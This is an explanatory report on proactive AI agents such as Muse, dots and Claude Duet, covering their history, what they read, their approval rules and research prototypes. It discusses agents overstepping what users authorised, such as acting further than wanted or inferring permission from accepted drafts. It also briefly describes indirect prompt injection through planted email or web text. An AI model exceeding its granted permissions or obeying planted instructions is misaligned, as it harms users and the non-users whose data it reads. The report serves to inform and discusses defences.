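# Proactive AI agents that volunteer suggestions from email, files and news: how they work and the risks to privacy and autonomy

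## What is a proactive agent, and what does a reader need to know first?

A proactive agent is an AI system that decides for itself when to offer help. It runs in the background, reads material such as the news and a person's email, files and calendar, and offers unrequested suggestions or finished work. A reactive assistant, like a familiar chatbot, answers only when asked. Researchers have built proactive software since the 1990s, but it reached the mass market only in autumn 2026, when Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a proactive agent within about six weeks.

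Suppose the owner of a small joinery gets an email from her timber supplier late one evening. It says oak will cost nine per cent more from January and asks her to confirm by Friday. A contract she signed two years ago, and has not opened since, fixes the price until the end of March unless import duty on timber goes up. During the night, a newspaper reports that the government has dropped its plan to raise that duty. When she picks up her phone at seven, she finds one suggestion from her AI agent, to turn down the increase. The agent gives its reason, with the contract clause and the news story, and includes a draft reply.

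Other software would have handled the same night differently:

| System | What sets it going | What the owner sees | What the supplier receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive assistant | Her question, if she thinks to ask it | An answer about the contract | Nothing, unless she asks for a reply |
| Scheduled digest | The clock, at the hour she chose | A summary of all the new mail | Nothing |
| Proactive agent that only suggests | The agent's own judgement that the email matters | One suggestion and a draft | Nothing until she sends the draft |
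| Proactive agent that also acts | The agent's own judgement that the email matters | A note that a reply has gone out | A refusal, sent overnight |

A digest and an agent that makes suggestions look much alike to their owner, since both put something on her screen before she has typed a word. *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI* (2026) objects that people often call reminders and recommendations proactive when the underlying mechanism is quite different. *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of the field by Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), offers a usable test of whether an intervention is proactive. The system must introduce something that its instructions did not already entail, such as a new task, a question or a moment to intervene. It must have had a real alternative, such as staying silent. It must also choose based on its estimate of the user's aims and the likely consequences. A timer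 set by the user fails this test because a preset rule determines when it goes off, so the system decides nothing.

Their last condition is that the system aims for a benefit that the user would endorse or that serves the shared task. An agent that volunteered a product suggestion purely for the seller's benefit would fail this condition, and the user might have no way to tell.

The wake decision is the agent's choice between staying silent and preparing a suggestion. The suggestion it then shows the user is a proposal. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) divides a proposal into the thing the agent puts forward, a rationale that ties it to this user, and an optional offer of further support. The joiner's screen had all three.

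Whether an agent may act is separate from whether it volunteers. A reactive assistant can act, for example by booking a flight on request, and the suggesting agent in the table volunteers ideas without acting on them. Tang and colleagues give an agent four options at any moment: stay silent, ask, assist, or act. Assisting means providing something the user can reject, such as a draft, while acting means committing resources or changing something outside the conversation. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly different scale of prepare, suggest and execute, where preparing means gathering material without showing it to anyone. Even an agent that "only suggests" may have prepared first, as the joiner's agent did when it went through her mail and opened her contract before she saw anything.

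One product can operate at several points on this scale at once. Oh and colleagues give the example of a developer who lets an agent edit test code freely but wants to review any change to the application itself. When they presented scenarios to 30 participants, trust fell sharply after a single case in which the agent went further than the person wanted, or not as far, even though its work was correct. Returning to the preferred level did not necessarily restore that trust. Thirty people's reactions to scenarios are weak evidence of how customers behave over months, but they suggest that users judge an agent's restraint separately from its competence.

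### The working parts

The agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. It has learned from a very large body of writing which words tend to follow others. A model cannot open a mailbox on its own, so developers give it tools, which are functions it can call to search mail, open a file or fetch a web page. In this report, an agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. The model requests a tool, the surrounding software runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model chooses the next step. A connector lets an agent read or act in another service, such as an inbox, a calendar or a file store.

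A model can only work from what fits in its context window, the amount of material it can take in at once. In the joiner's case, the window would hold the developer's standing instructions, some notes about her, the supplier's email, a page of the contract and the news story, joined into one stream of text. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Gemini 3, a family of Google models, has a window of a million tokens, but *Building Personal Intelligence*, a Google paper, reports that a user's emails and photos alone often exceed this by orders of magnitude (Venkatachary, 2026). Some process therefore has to pick out the few pieces that matter, and if it picks the wrong ones, a suggestion can go wrong before the model has reasoned about anything.

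Memory is the information about the user that an agent stores and puts back into its context window in later sessions. Users of Claude, Anthropic's model, can see the stored items in a list of topics and edit or delete each one. Claude's memory leaves out subjects such as health or beliefs unless the user opts in, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). Memory makes a volunteered suggestion feel personal, but it isn't part of the definition of a proactive agent. Tang and colleagues state that an agent can be proactive without any long-term memory.

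Permissions determine what an agent may read and do, and the private information they let it read is the user context. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the launch announcement for its agent, says that people choose whether Muse may only read their mail or also send it. Background reading can require a separate permission. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse* help page says that users of Pulse, an earlier ChatGPT feature, had to switch on "Allow proactive activity" in the settings for Gmail before ChatGPT would read their mail in the background. An approval rule sets which actions the agent must ask about before taking them.

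Tang and colleagues add that the system should check permission against a record and never infer it from behaviour. If the joiner has accepted ten draft replies in a row, the agent has learned something about her taste, but she has not authorised it to send the eleventh.

The single stream of text also makes possible an attack called indirect prompt injection. Someone plants text in an email, file or web page that the agent will read, and that text changes what the agent does. A reactive assistant reads such text when its user asks it to look at the source, but a proactive agent may open a stranger's email soon after it arrives, with nobody watching.

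### From desktop helpers to always-on agents

*Knowing Isn't Understanding* (2026) traces proactive agents to browsing and retrieval agents, from 1995 onward, that monitored what a user was doing and brought up related documents without a query. Another early example is Lumière, a project that Microsoft researchers began in 1993. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013; first published in 1998) describes a prototype for the Excel spreadsheet program. The prototype monitored mouse and keyboard events for signs that the user was having trouble, such as searching through several menus, then selecting the whole sheet, then pausing. From these events it computed a probability for each of about 40 problems the user might be having, and a separate probability that the user would welcome help at that moment. A small window appeared only when the second probability passed a threshold,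 which the user could adjust with a slider.

Microsoft shipped a descendant of this work in January 1997 as the Office Assistant, whose best-known character was an animated paperclip. The company left out the part that estimated whether the user wanted help. The product used the probability models only when someone asked it a question, and simple rules decided when the character offered tips. Horvitz recalls in *Lumiere Project*, a retrospective page, that when the researchers heard the plan, they worried the tips would distract people. The tips did distract people, and users found the paperclip intrusive. Microsoft turned it off by default in Office XP and dropped it in Office 2007. The shipped product never made a wake decision in the researchers' sense, so it would be unfair to blame that decision for the product's failure.

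Phones came next. In June 2012 Google announced Google Now, which put cards on the screen with the day's weather, the traffic before a commute or the score of a favourite team. Google wrote in its announcement, *Android @ I/O*, that there was "no digging required". Google Now was new in giving people everyday information when it became useful, on a device they carried everywhere. The cards Google advertised covered a handful of familiar subjects, though. *Knowing Isn't Understanding* identifies this as a general limit of anticipatory systems, which can offer only actions, items or documents from a set that somebody defined beforehand.

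Language models widened that set greatly, since a model can write a suggestion that no designer had listed. OpenAI moved in this direction in steps. ChatGPT's Tasks feature already let users set up, for instance, a scheduled digest of the news at seven every morning. On 25 September 2025, OpenAI released a preview of Pulse, which VentureBeat, a technology news site, described as a shift from manual to more automated. Each night, ChatGPT went through the user's chat history, memory and feedback, chose topics, researched them and presented the results as cards the next day. OpenAI's reasoning, given in *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025), was that a chatbot that waits for questions "is limited by what you know to ask for". Users could also connect Gmail and Google Calendar, which were both off by default.

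Pulse was only partly proactive by Tang and colleagues' test. It chose what to offer, but it sent a set of cards every morning, so it hardly chose whether to offer anything. Many of the early testers, a group of college students, started to find it useful only after they told ChatGPT what they wanted to see, which made Pulse more like a tool that responds to requests. OpenAI later announced that it would retire Pulse and move daily briefings into scheduled tasks, which the user sets up.

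Google's Personal Intelligence, which launched as a beta in the United States on 14 January 2026, let the Gemini assistant reason across Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search together. Combining these sources was new, but the product still mostly waited for a question. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026), a Google vice president, describes standing in line at a tyre shop without knowing the tyre size for the family minivan. When asked, Gemini supplied the size, suggested all-weather tyres, citing road trips it had found in the photos, and read the licence plate from a picture.

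The agents released in autumn 2026 combined the two halves. Meta introduced Muse on 8 September. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) described it as more proactive than a typical chatbot and able to run for longer, two traits that the whole group shares. OpenAI followed on 29 September with dots, which its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe as "always-on agents" that keep working between conversations. Anthropic opened a research preview of Claude Duet on 21 October. These agents went well beyond a morning page of cards, because they could take on a job at any hour and carry it out within the user's approval rules.

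In the column *Profoundly Proactive*, Siegler (2026), an investor who had tried Muse and dots, argues that people keep using this generation of assistants, unlike earlier ones, because it volunteers suggestions. People who can ask for anything often cannot think what to ask for, so they try one idea and drift away. In Siegler's view, an agent that nudges them solves this problem. Muse was still at the top of Apple's App Store six weeks after its launch, which fits the argument, though being free and made by Meta also helps it.

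### Two tensions

An agent can be more helpful when it has more to read. Without the contract, the joiner's agent could only report that the price of oak is going up, and without the news story it could not tell whether the exception for import duty applies. Siegler sees access as the main hurdle for the new products, because people must first be comfortable connecting their email and calendars, and thinks Google and Apple have an advantage because they already hold so much of this data. But each new source adds to what a mistake or a break-in could expose, and gives outsiders another place to leave text for the agent to find. It also involves other people, such as the supplier, who wrote to a customer and never agreed to have software compare the message with a contract and the morning's news. Someone in the supplier's position is a non-user, a person whose data the agent reads without their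 consent.

The other tension is over attention, because each unrequested suggestion partly decides what the user thinks about next. That is the purpose of the suggestion when the joiner would otherwise have missed the clause. *Report on The 1st Workshop on Human-Centered Proactive and Personalized Agents* (2026) says that a timely suggestion can lighten a person's load or reveal a gap in their knowledge, but that a poorly grounded one may steer people away from their own goals. Platformer's newsletter column *ChatGPT develops a Pulse* described OpenAI's cards as "a new feed to scroll".

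The Lumière researchers saw this steering decades earlier. They told people working in Excel that an experimental help system would guess how to help them, but the advice came from human experts who watched a copy of the screen in another room. Even when the advice was off the mark, people read it carefully and often tried the features it mentioned. The experts took this as proof that they had guessed right and sent more of the same advice, which led users further from what they were trying to do. An agent that treats every accepted suggestion as a sign of what its user wants could fall into the same loop, and a user busy with the suggestion may struggle to notice.

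## What do today's products read, and what do they do unasked?

Companies are building proactive agents for different customers. Meta built Muse for anyone with a phone, and its launch examples include planning a dinner party and lowering a bill. Anthropic built Duet for professionals and small-business owners, such as the joiner with invoices to chase and meetings to arrange. OpenAI pitches dots at both groups. Google's competing product is Gemini Spark, and, as Siegler noted, Google already holds much of the data such an agent needs.

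In early December 2026, the three agents launched in the autumn compare as follows:

| | Muse (Meta) | dots (OpenAI) | Claude Duet (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 8 September | 29 September; Plus subscribers from 2 December | 21 October, as a research preview |
| What it can read | Email, calendar, finance, health and smart-home services that the user connects | Any of more than 4,000 apps that the user connects, and websites | Apps the user has connected to Claude, such as email and calendar |
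| What it does unasked | Makes suggestions from details it remembers | Looks for ways to help, using read-only tools | Sends a morning brief and checks apps every few hours |
| When it asks first | Before sensitive actions, such as sending email or buying | As the user's rules require, and before website sign-ins and purchases | Before it sends, pays, signs or deletes |
| Where it works | A dedicated virtual machine in Meta's cloud | Its own cloud computer and browser | In the background, with phone apps and claude.ai as the way in |
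| What it remembers | What it learns in use, until told to forget | ChatGPT's memory, plus what it learns in use | Claude's memory |
| Who can get it | People in the US and Canada | Adults on paid ChatGPT plans, including in Europe | US Pro and Max subscribers, by waitlist |
| Price | Free for most needs, with paid plans for more | Part of the plan; Plus costs $20 a month | Part of the plan for now; later price not disclosed |
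| Users | Over 10 million set-ups by 21 October | No separate figure given | No figure given |

### What the agents can read

Muse reaches further into home life than the other products. It connects to financial accounts, health data and smart-home devices as well as email and calendars, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026). It can also use what people do on Meta's own services. In one of Meta's examples, Muse turns a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list, suggests a menu for a dinner party, and recalls the guests' dietary restrictions before it sends the invitations. Muse knows these restrictions because the host, not the guests, once mentioned them. They can reveal a guest's illness or religion, even though the guests aren't Muse users in this example.

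A dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese edition of the launch post. OpenAI's help page *Getting started with your dot* says that a dot starts with context from ChatGPT's memory and then learns how its user likes to work. Someone who has confided in ChatGPT for two years therefore gets an agent that already has a good deal of information about them.

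Duet reuses more of a person's existing setup than the other products do. *Anthropic introduces Claude Duet, a proactive AI agent for professionals* (Dotson, 2026) reports that it takes over the memory, skills and app connections a person has set up in Claude, with no additional setup. This is convenient, but it changes what an old permission allows. Suppose the joiner connected her inbox to Claude in the spring so that she could ask it questions. Once she starts using Duet, the same connection lets an agent check that inbox on its own schedule. ChatGPT Pulse, by contrast, had a separate switch for background reading.

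Subscribers can't get Duet by accident, because they have to join a waitlist and then open a separate app whose purpose is to work unprompted. But agreeing to use Duet is a broader choice than agreeing to each source, and the list of possible sources keeps growing. In November, Anthropic began a beta that lets US subscribers link bank, credit card, loan and investment accounts to Claude. Its release notes describe this as a way for people to ask about their own money, but don't specify whether Duet may look at those accounts unasked.

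### What happens in the background

OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a television that the user bought a few weeks ago. The dot notices that the price has dropped by $300, checks the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. To do this, it has to know about the purchase, presumably from a receipt, look up the current price unprompted, and find and interpret the store's policy. The user may not have known that a refund was possible. OpenAI's other examples, such as an unexpected rise in an internet bill or a clash of shifts at a volunteer event, follow the same pattern.

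Each morning, Duet sends a short brief on the most important items in the connected apps. For the rest of the day it watches those apps and, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026), sends a message "only when something needs your attention". For example, it might spot an unpaid invoice and draft a reminder.

Duet checks connected accounts every few hours rather than watching them continually, which would use up a subscriber's allowance much faster, as Shao (2026) explains in *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI’s personal AI assistant race with Duet*. The delay wouldn't hurt the joiner, whose supplier wrote in the evening and wanted an answer by Friday, but it would be too long for a customer who needed a quote within the hour.

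Those checks also count against the same usage limits as ordinary conversations with Claude, even on days when the user types nothing and Duet finds nothing to report. OpenAI at first limited dots to Pro subscribers. In *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, says this was because the feature needs a lot of computing power and a small release would show how people use it. OpenAI credits efficiency improvements for later extending dots to Plus subscribers at no extra charge.

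Muse is the most open-ended of the three. A user can give it a large goal, and it makes a plan and works on it by itself, including filling in forms or negotiating. It returns to the user when something changes or when it needs approval. Meta's examples include getting a better price for a used car and revising a training plan when other parts of the user's life change.

### Dots: reading without the power to act

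While a dot is looking for ways to help, it uses read-only tools, which can search a mailbox or open a file but cannot change anything in them.

Suppose the joiner's dot misreads her contract overnight and concludes that she must accept the price increase at once. It cannot send the acceptance at that stage, because the surrounding software gives it no function for sending. In the morning she gets a bad suggestion, but nothing has gone to the supplier. A written instruction such as "never send email without asking" would protect her less well, because the model would have to apply it correctly every time, whereas read-only tools prevent sending even when the model's judgement fails.

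Separate controls govern an agent's actions. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users give a dot goals and define what it can do on its own. They can set preferences through a feature called Custom Rules, and a separate check runs before a dot acts. A user might let a dot rearrange appointments freely but require it to ask before writing to a customer.

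This design separates the agent's powers, but its conclusions still pass from one stage to the next. If the draft acceptance rests on a misread clause and the joiner approves it without opening the contract, she sends the mistake herself. Read-only tools make background reading safer for the accounts, since a dot cannot alter or delete anything, but they don't reduce the privacy risk because they don't limit how much a dot reads.

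Since 2 December, ChatGPT's dots have been able to sign in to websites with saved logins once the user approves. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) points out that the user approves only the sign-in, and the dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. One approval can therefore give the dot access to an account for much longer than the task takes. OpenAI keeps the password from the AI model when the login comes from 1Password, a password manager. It acknowledges that its protections against hidden instructions on web pages reduce the risk but don't remove it.

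### Duet: pausing at four kinds of action

Duet can do a lot of work without asking, but it pauses before it sends, pays, signs or deletes. Sending, paying and signing each affect someone else or commit the user to something, and deleting can destroy the only copy of a file. An apology afterwards may not undo any of these actions, but the user can throw away a draft letter or a sales forecast before anyone else sees it.

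In the joiner's case, Duet could write the refusal before she woke up, but it would wait for her to decide whether to send it.

Anthropic adds two automatic checks to this human one. Both rely on a classifier, a model that sorts its input into categories such as "allow" and "block". One classifier reviews Duet's actions and is meant to stop steps that the user did not ask for. The other, which is new with Duet, checks each message for leaks of sensitive information. Anthropic designed it to reject requests to share the most sensitive tier.

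The human check and the message check should catch different mistakes. The joiner, reading the draft at seven in the morning, would probably notice if it refused the wrong increase, but she might miss that the third paragraph mentions what another supplier charges her, which she promised to keep to herself. A leak check is meant to catch that, although a timber price may well fall outside the strictest tier.

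A rule based on four verbs is easy to remember, but it leaves some cases unclear. If an agent changes a figure in a spreadsheet that the joiner shares with her accountant, it has not obviously sent, paid, signed or deleted anything, yet the accountant may file a tax return based on the new number. Anthropic's broader promise that Duet checks with people before acting on their behalf could cover this case, but only if Duet treats the edit as acting on her behalf.

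Meta's main control is a second agent, called the Sentinel, which runs separately from Muse on the same machine and must approve any action by Muse before it reaches the internet. The Sentinel asks the user when it needs permission. In principle, this check can catch a harmful action that nobody thought to put on a list, as long as the Sentinel recognises the harm. Axios reported that Muse asks before sensitive actions such as sending an email, but goes ahead with lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised.

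When the agent has to ask for approval depends largely on the user's own rules in dots, a short list of actions in Duet, and the Sentinel in Muse. Custom Rules suit people who will take the trouble to write them, but most people likely won't, and a sensible default would probably serve them better. Separately, users may approve requests without reading them.

The agents also differ in how easily a user can follow their work. Muse shows a full record of what it has done and plans to do. Duet cannot yet show its browser, so a user cannot watch it work on a website. Being able to follow the work matters most for long tasks, where a final request for approval may depend on dozens of earlier steps.

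Muse can pay through Link, a service from the payments company Stripe, which hides the buyer's real card details from the seller by creating a card number that works only once. Link also covers eligible purchases for loss, damage and returns. In the United States, ChatGPT, a dot's parent app, can complete purchases for Plus subscribers through a feature called Wallet, again with their approval. A one-time card number limits what a dishonest seller can do with it afterwards. If someone approves the wrong purchase, a return guarantee might help, but the one-time number won't.

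### Where the data sits and what the companies do with it

All of this requires the agent to keep running when the user's phone is off. Muse and dots do so on computers that the company owns or rents, so the user's private information has to be sent there. Meta stores each person's data and login details on a dedicated virtual machine, a computer simulated in software and isolated from other people's agents.

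In September, Meta announced that it would introduce a Confidential VM later in the year, encrypted with a key that only the user holds, so that "not even Meta can access it". This implies that the standard version lacks this protection. Meta says it keeps conversations and the data on the machine away from its advertising systems, but users have to trust Meta on this, and reports of privacy failures in Muse give them some reason to hesitate.

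Meta trains its models on people's interactions with Muse unless they opt out. ChatGPT also has a training setting that applies to a dot's work, and Xcelcor recommends that users check it before they approve a login. These settings deserve more attention with a proactive agent than with a chatbot, because a chatbot user types or uploads most of what the company receives, while an agent's work can include material from a whole inbox, much of it written by other people.

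Claude's memory, which Duet uses, is on by default for individual plans. Muse users can tell the agent to forget particular things it has learned, but if it learned a fact from an email, that email presumably stays in the inbox, where the agent could come across it again unless the user also changes its access.

### Who has them

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent, about six weeks after its launch. According to the same figures, about a quarter of them, or roughly 2.5 million people, use it on any given day. An agent that works in the background may still be reading for the others.

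Dots could soon overtake it. ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying subscribers, counting business plans (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). These subscribers are the potential audience, though many may never create a dot. Some will encounter one at work, because since 18 November dots have been available in eligible Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces unless an administrator opts out.

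Europeans have less choice. Dots reached the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland on 2 December, when Muse and Duet were not yet available to consumers there (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide*). Duet's release remains the smallest of the three by design. Even in the United States, its waitlist is open only to individual Pro and Max subscribers, and companies on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans cannot join yet.

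### What early users liked and disliked

The first reviews of dots were mostly warm. In *OpenAI's Dots*, a first look for the Apple news site MacStories, Voorhees (2026) describes setting up a dot at OpenAI's developer conference and using it more and more over the next few days. This fits Siegler's view that people keep returning to an assistant that brings them ideas. But a gadget reviewer's first few days with a new product are weak evidence that it will stay useful.

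Others were warier. The technology site Engadget ran its launch report, *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* (Bonifacic, 2026), under the line "Sure, seems safe."

Most of the favourable accounts of Duet come from inside Anthropic. Boris Cherny, who works on the company's coding agent, talks through to-do lists with Duet on walks. Karan Ahuja, who leads the Duet team, uses it to schedule interviews with users and ship code. These uses are believable, but the people describing them know the product unusually well and have an interest in its success.

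One complaint is that background checks use up an allowance that subscribers also need for their own questions. Another is that Duet puts work first, so it treats personal errands such as booking tickets as less urgent. Dotson also reports that this early version may misread an email thread or misjudge what is urgent. That would be the most serious fault for the joiner, because she relies on Duet to contact her only when something matters. If it mistook the supplier's email for a routine price list, she would hear nothing, just as she would on a day with no important mail.

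## How does an agent turn many sources into one suggestion?

An agent first has to judge whether a new email matters, and it can already go wrong here by mistaking an important email for a routine price list. It then has to find the relevant parts of the user's files, draw a conclusion from them, present it in a usable form, and learn from the user's reaction. The user sees only the result, so a mistake along the way can be hard to spot.

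In another example, the joiner gets an email on the evening of Tuesday 1 December from the company that sells her design software. The company is moving all its customers to one billing date, so her yearly subscription will renew on 1 January instead of 1 March. Her contract lets her cancel with 28 days' written notice before the renewal date. A trade website reported that morning that the company will charge 30 per cent more for renewals from January. In the spring, she had told her agent that she would drop the software if its price rose. On Wednesday morning, the agent suggests that she cancel by Friday.

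### The steps in symbols

The appendix to *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* gives a compact notation for this process. Without the subscripts for time and user, it comes to three lines:

w = W(o, H)

Z′ = R(o, H, Z)

P = (c, r, s)

The first line is the wake decision, the second is the search for relevant user context, and the third is the proposal.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the joiner's case |
|---|---|---|
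| o | The current observation, meaning what the agent has just taken in from its surroundings | The vendor's email and the day's news |
| H | The history of dealings between the agent and the user | Her earlier requests and her reactions to past suggestions |
| W, w | The wake decision, and its result | Yes, this deserves a closer look |
| Z | The user context that the agent may read under its permissions | Her mail, her files and the agent's notes about her |
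| R, Z′ | Retrieval, and the part of the user context that it picks out | The cancellation clause, and her remark about the price |
| P | The proposal | The message on her phone on Wednesday |
| c | The thing the agent advances | Cancel the subscription by Friday |
| r | The reason, tied to this user | The new date, the notice period, the price rise and her remark |
| s | Any further help the agent offers | A draft cancellation letter |

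A further function, π, stands for the agent itself, which turns o, H and Z′ into P.

W and R describe what an agent does and need not be separate pieces of software. In TGL, one of the research systems the paper uses, a component watches the user's activity and calls the language model only when it determines that help is needed. ProPerSim, another of these systems, fetches the user's stored preferences from memory before it makes a recommendation. In other agents, one language model does everything in a single pass, with no identifiable moment when it "wakes". The model can also produce the three parts of P together, rather than choosing an action first and finding a reason afterwards.

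### What starts the agent, and what makes it go on

An agent needs a trigger before it can decide anything. Oh and colleagues distinguish a request the user has already made, an outside event such as a new email, and a review the agent starts itself. Duet's check every few hours is such a review. An agent can also react to changes on the screen. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), which simulates a phone for testing agents, gives the assistant the user's recent actions in each app, new emails, messages and calendar events, and the current state of the system.

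The trigger only starts the agent looking. The agent must then decide whether to investigate further before it has the information that would settle the question. In the joiner's case, the vendor's email looks like dull billing news and becomes urgent only in light of the contract, which the agent has not yet opened. In the notation, W likewise depends on o and H but not on Z.

One way around this is for the agent to take a quick first look, read further if the email might matter, and then decide whether to suggest anything. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* allows for this by letting the agent recommend nothing. Passing more emails on for further reading catches more hidden deadlines, but it also uses more computing and means the agent reads private files on many evenings without making a suggestion.

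The order in which information arrives also matters. If the news of the price rise had come out in October, the agent could have done little but remember it, since the joiner had months left to decide. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a need may stay unresolved across many interactions, or become actionable only when something changes later. An agent that considers each event once and then forgets it will miss such cases, however well it reasons about the event.

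### Finding the right pages

Once it has decided to go on, the agent has to find the contract. The email contains neither "cancel" nor "notice period", so a search for similar documents would mostly bring up other billing emails. The agent has to infer from the renewal date that the user may want to know how to cancel, and then search for that.

*Beyond Reactivity* (Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of search on 1,000 generated cases. Each case had a fictional office worker and about 80 emails, calendar entries and documents, totalling about 108,000 tokens. It also contained one hidden problem, such as a missed deadline or an overdue review. The evidence for the problem was often spread over several documents, mixed in with distractors of similar length and relevance to the worker's job. The model had to find the evidence, name the problem, and choose the one action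 out of about 25 that would solve it.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did best, scoring 40 per cent on the final step. Both are several generations old, so the pattern of errors is more useful than the score. GPT-5 found only 59 per cent of the relevant documents, even though it had all of them in its context window. Pasternak and colleagues also tested three agent frameworks that looked documents up with search tools. None scored above 11 per cent on the final step, although they ran on GPT-5-mini, which nearly matched GPT-5 when it received all the documents at once. The frameworks differed in other ways too, but the researchers think the search tools probably caused the low scores. A whole mailbox rarely fits in a context window, so commercial agents have to search.

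In the same test, GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, was poor at picking out the right documents but described the hidden problem about as accurately as GPT-5 did. It seems to have guessed from the general situation, and it chose the right action only half as often as GPT-5. So a sensible-sounding explanation doesn't prove that the agent read the joiner's contract. She could check if the agent quoted the cancellation clause and linked to the page.

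### The conclusion that no source contains

With the right pages in its context window, the agent can put them together. Someone who had only one of its four sources would reach a different conclusion, or none:

| Source | What it contains | What a reader would conclude from it alone |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's email | The subscription renews on 1 January | A billing date has moved |
| The contract | Cancelling takes 28 days' written notice | With renewal on 1 March, she has until 1 February |
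| The news story | Renewals cost 30 per cent more from January | The software is getting dearer for somebody |
| The agent's memory | She would drop the software if it got dearer | There is nothing to do yet |

None of these sources contains the date Friday 4 December, which the agent gets by counting back 28 days from the new renewal date. The news story makes the deadline important, and her remark in the spring is why the agent makes a recommendation instead of only reporting the deadline.

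Leaving out any source changes the result. Without the email, the agent would infer that she had until February. Without the contract, it might infer that she could cancel on New Year's Eve. Without the news, it would probably have had no reason to contact her. If she had never mentioned the price, the honest suggestion would be "you have until Friday to decide", because a price rise alone isn't evidence that she wants to leave.

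Each link also adds an assumption. The agent assumes that the vendor has the right to move the renewal date, but another clause in the contract may forbid this. It also assumes that the price rise covers the joiner's plan, but the news story may have been about larger customers. The advice could therefore be wrong even if every source is accurate. The joiner cannot look up the conclusion anywhere, so she has to check the links, which she can do only if the agent shows them to her.

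A real mailbox holds many such problems at once. *TIDE* (2026) describes a method in which an agent looks for them in rounds. In each round, the agent applies reusable patterns of reasoning to the documents, emails and calendar entries, taking account of what it has already found. With four language models, this method found and solved more problems than a single pass or several agents working in parallel. It also found bugs in software, which suggests that working in rounds helps with hidden problems in general.

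### The proposal, and what the agent learns from it

The joiner's message on Wednesday might read: "Cancel your design software by Friday to avoid a year at the higher price. The renewal date has moved to 1 January, and your contract requires 28 days' notice. I've drafted the letter." The draft saves her perhaps ten minutes, but it makes cancelling easier than ringing the vendor to ask for the old price. The agent could equally have drafted that request, so its choice to draft the cancellation letter favours one course of action.

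Her response then becomes part of the history, H, for the next decision. Oh and colleagues recommend that an agent keep observed facts, such as an explicit permission, separate from inferences, such as how much the user trusts it, and revise both as new evidence comes in. If the joiner sends the letter, the agent can record as a fact that she has given notice. If she swipes the message away, it can conclude much less. She may have cancelled already, like the software more than she said in the spring, or have been busy when the message arrived. If the agent records that she is "not interested in subscription deadlines", it will not alert her to the next one.

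Three research systems from 2026 develop different parts of this pipeline. ProAct searches and reasons before anyone needs the result, Coco uses a person's screen to learn when help is welcome, and PASK tries to detect a need within seconds while people are talking.

### ProAct: preparing in idle time

An agent is idle for most of the day and can use this time to work on things the user hasn't asked about yet. People seem to like this. In the scenario study by Oh and colleagues, participants often turned down help that competed with what they were doing, but accepted help when the agent worked while they slept, even if they then had to correct the result.

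Knowing what to prepare is difficult. In *Anticipate and Learn*, Hu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) designed ProAct to predict the user's next needs and spend its idle time on the most promising ones. In their example, a user has just asked the agent to schedule a project review for ten o'clock the next morning. ProAct predicts up to three things the user may want next, drops any prediction with a confidence below 0.6, and adds gaps it has found in its own memory. It rates each candidate from 0 to 100 on relevance to the user, how much knowledge is missing, how much the work would add to its memory, and timeliness, then averages the four ratings to get the candidate's score.

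Slides for the review score 95, 80, 90 and 95, an average of 90. A checklist for the agenda scores only 54, because old agendas in memory already cover most of it. ProAct researches a candidate immediately only if it scores 60 or more. The agent first checks the information it already has, then searches for the rest and writes a short note that records the source of each piece of evidence.

ProAct uses a separate score to decide whether to interrupt the user with the result. It estimates the value of the finished work, subtracts the estimated burden of the interruption, and adds 50. Any item scoring above 40 qualifies for a notification, but ProAct immediately sends only the one with the highest score. It saves the others for a suitable moment in a later conversation or stores them in memory without comment. These default settings favour interrupting, since an item can qualify even when the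 estimated burden is a few points higher than the value.

To test ProAct, Hu and colleagues wrote 200 scenarios in 40 fields, such as tax filing and group travel. In each one, a language model played a user with a series of needs, some of which followed naturally from earlier ones. Someone who has just learned that an employer matches pension contributions, for instance, will probably ask how to enrol. If the assistant had already covered a need, the simulated user didn't ask about it. The researchers compared ProAct with a purely reactive assistant and with a version that did background research without predicting what the user would need:

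| Average per scenario | Reactive assistant | Idle research without prediction | ProAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns until all essential needs are covered | 8.11 | 8.04 | 6.91 |
| Turns in which the user has to ask | 9.14 | 9.04 | 8.08 |
| Share of claims without support | 13.2% | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| Extra tokens used | 0 | 69,800 | 111,800 |

Background research without a prediction helped very little, using almost 70,000 tokens per scenario to save less than a tenth of a turn. ProAct saved 1.2 turns and anticipated about 43 per cent of the predictable needs. Making frequent suggestions did not achieve similar results. When Hu and colleagues adapted an earlier design, ProactiveAgent, to the same scenarios, it proposed something in about 70 per cent of turns but anticipated only 32 of 1,572 predictable needs, compared with 703 for ProAct.

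The benefit of more searching soon levelled off. In a smaller test with 50 scenarios, raising the search budget from 4 to 16 increased the share of needs that ProAct anticipated from 25 to 43 per cent, but did not steadily reduce the number of questions the user had to ask. ProAct addressed the main needs first, and the extra searches went to later or less important ones.

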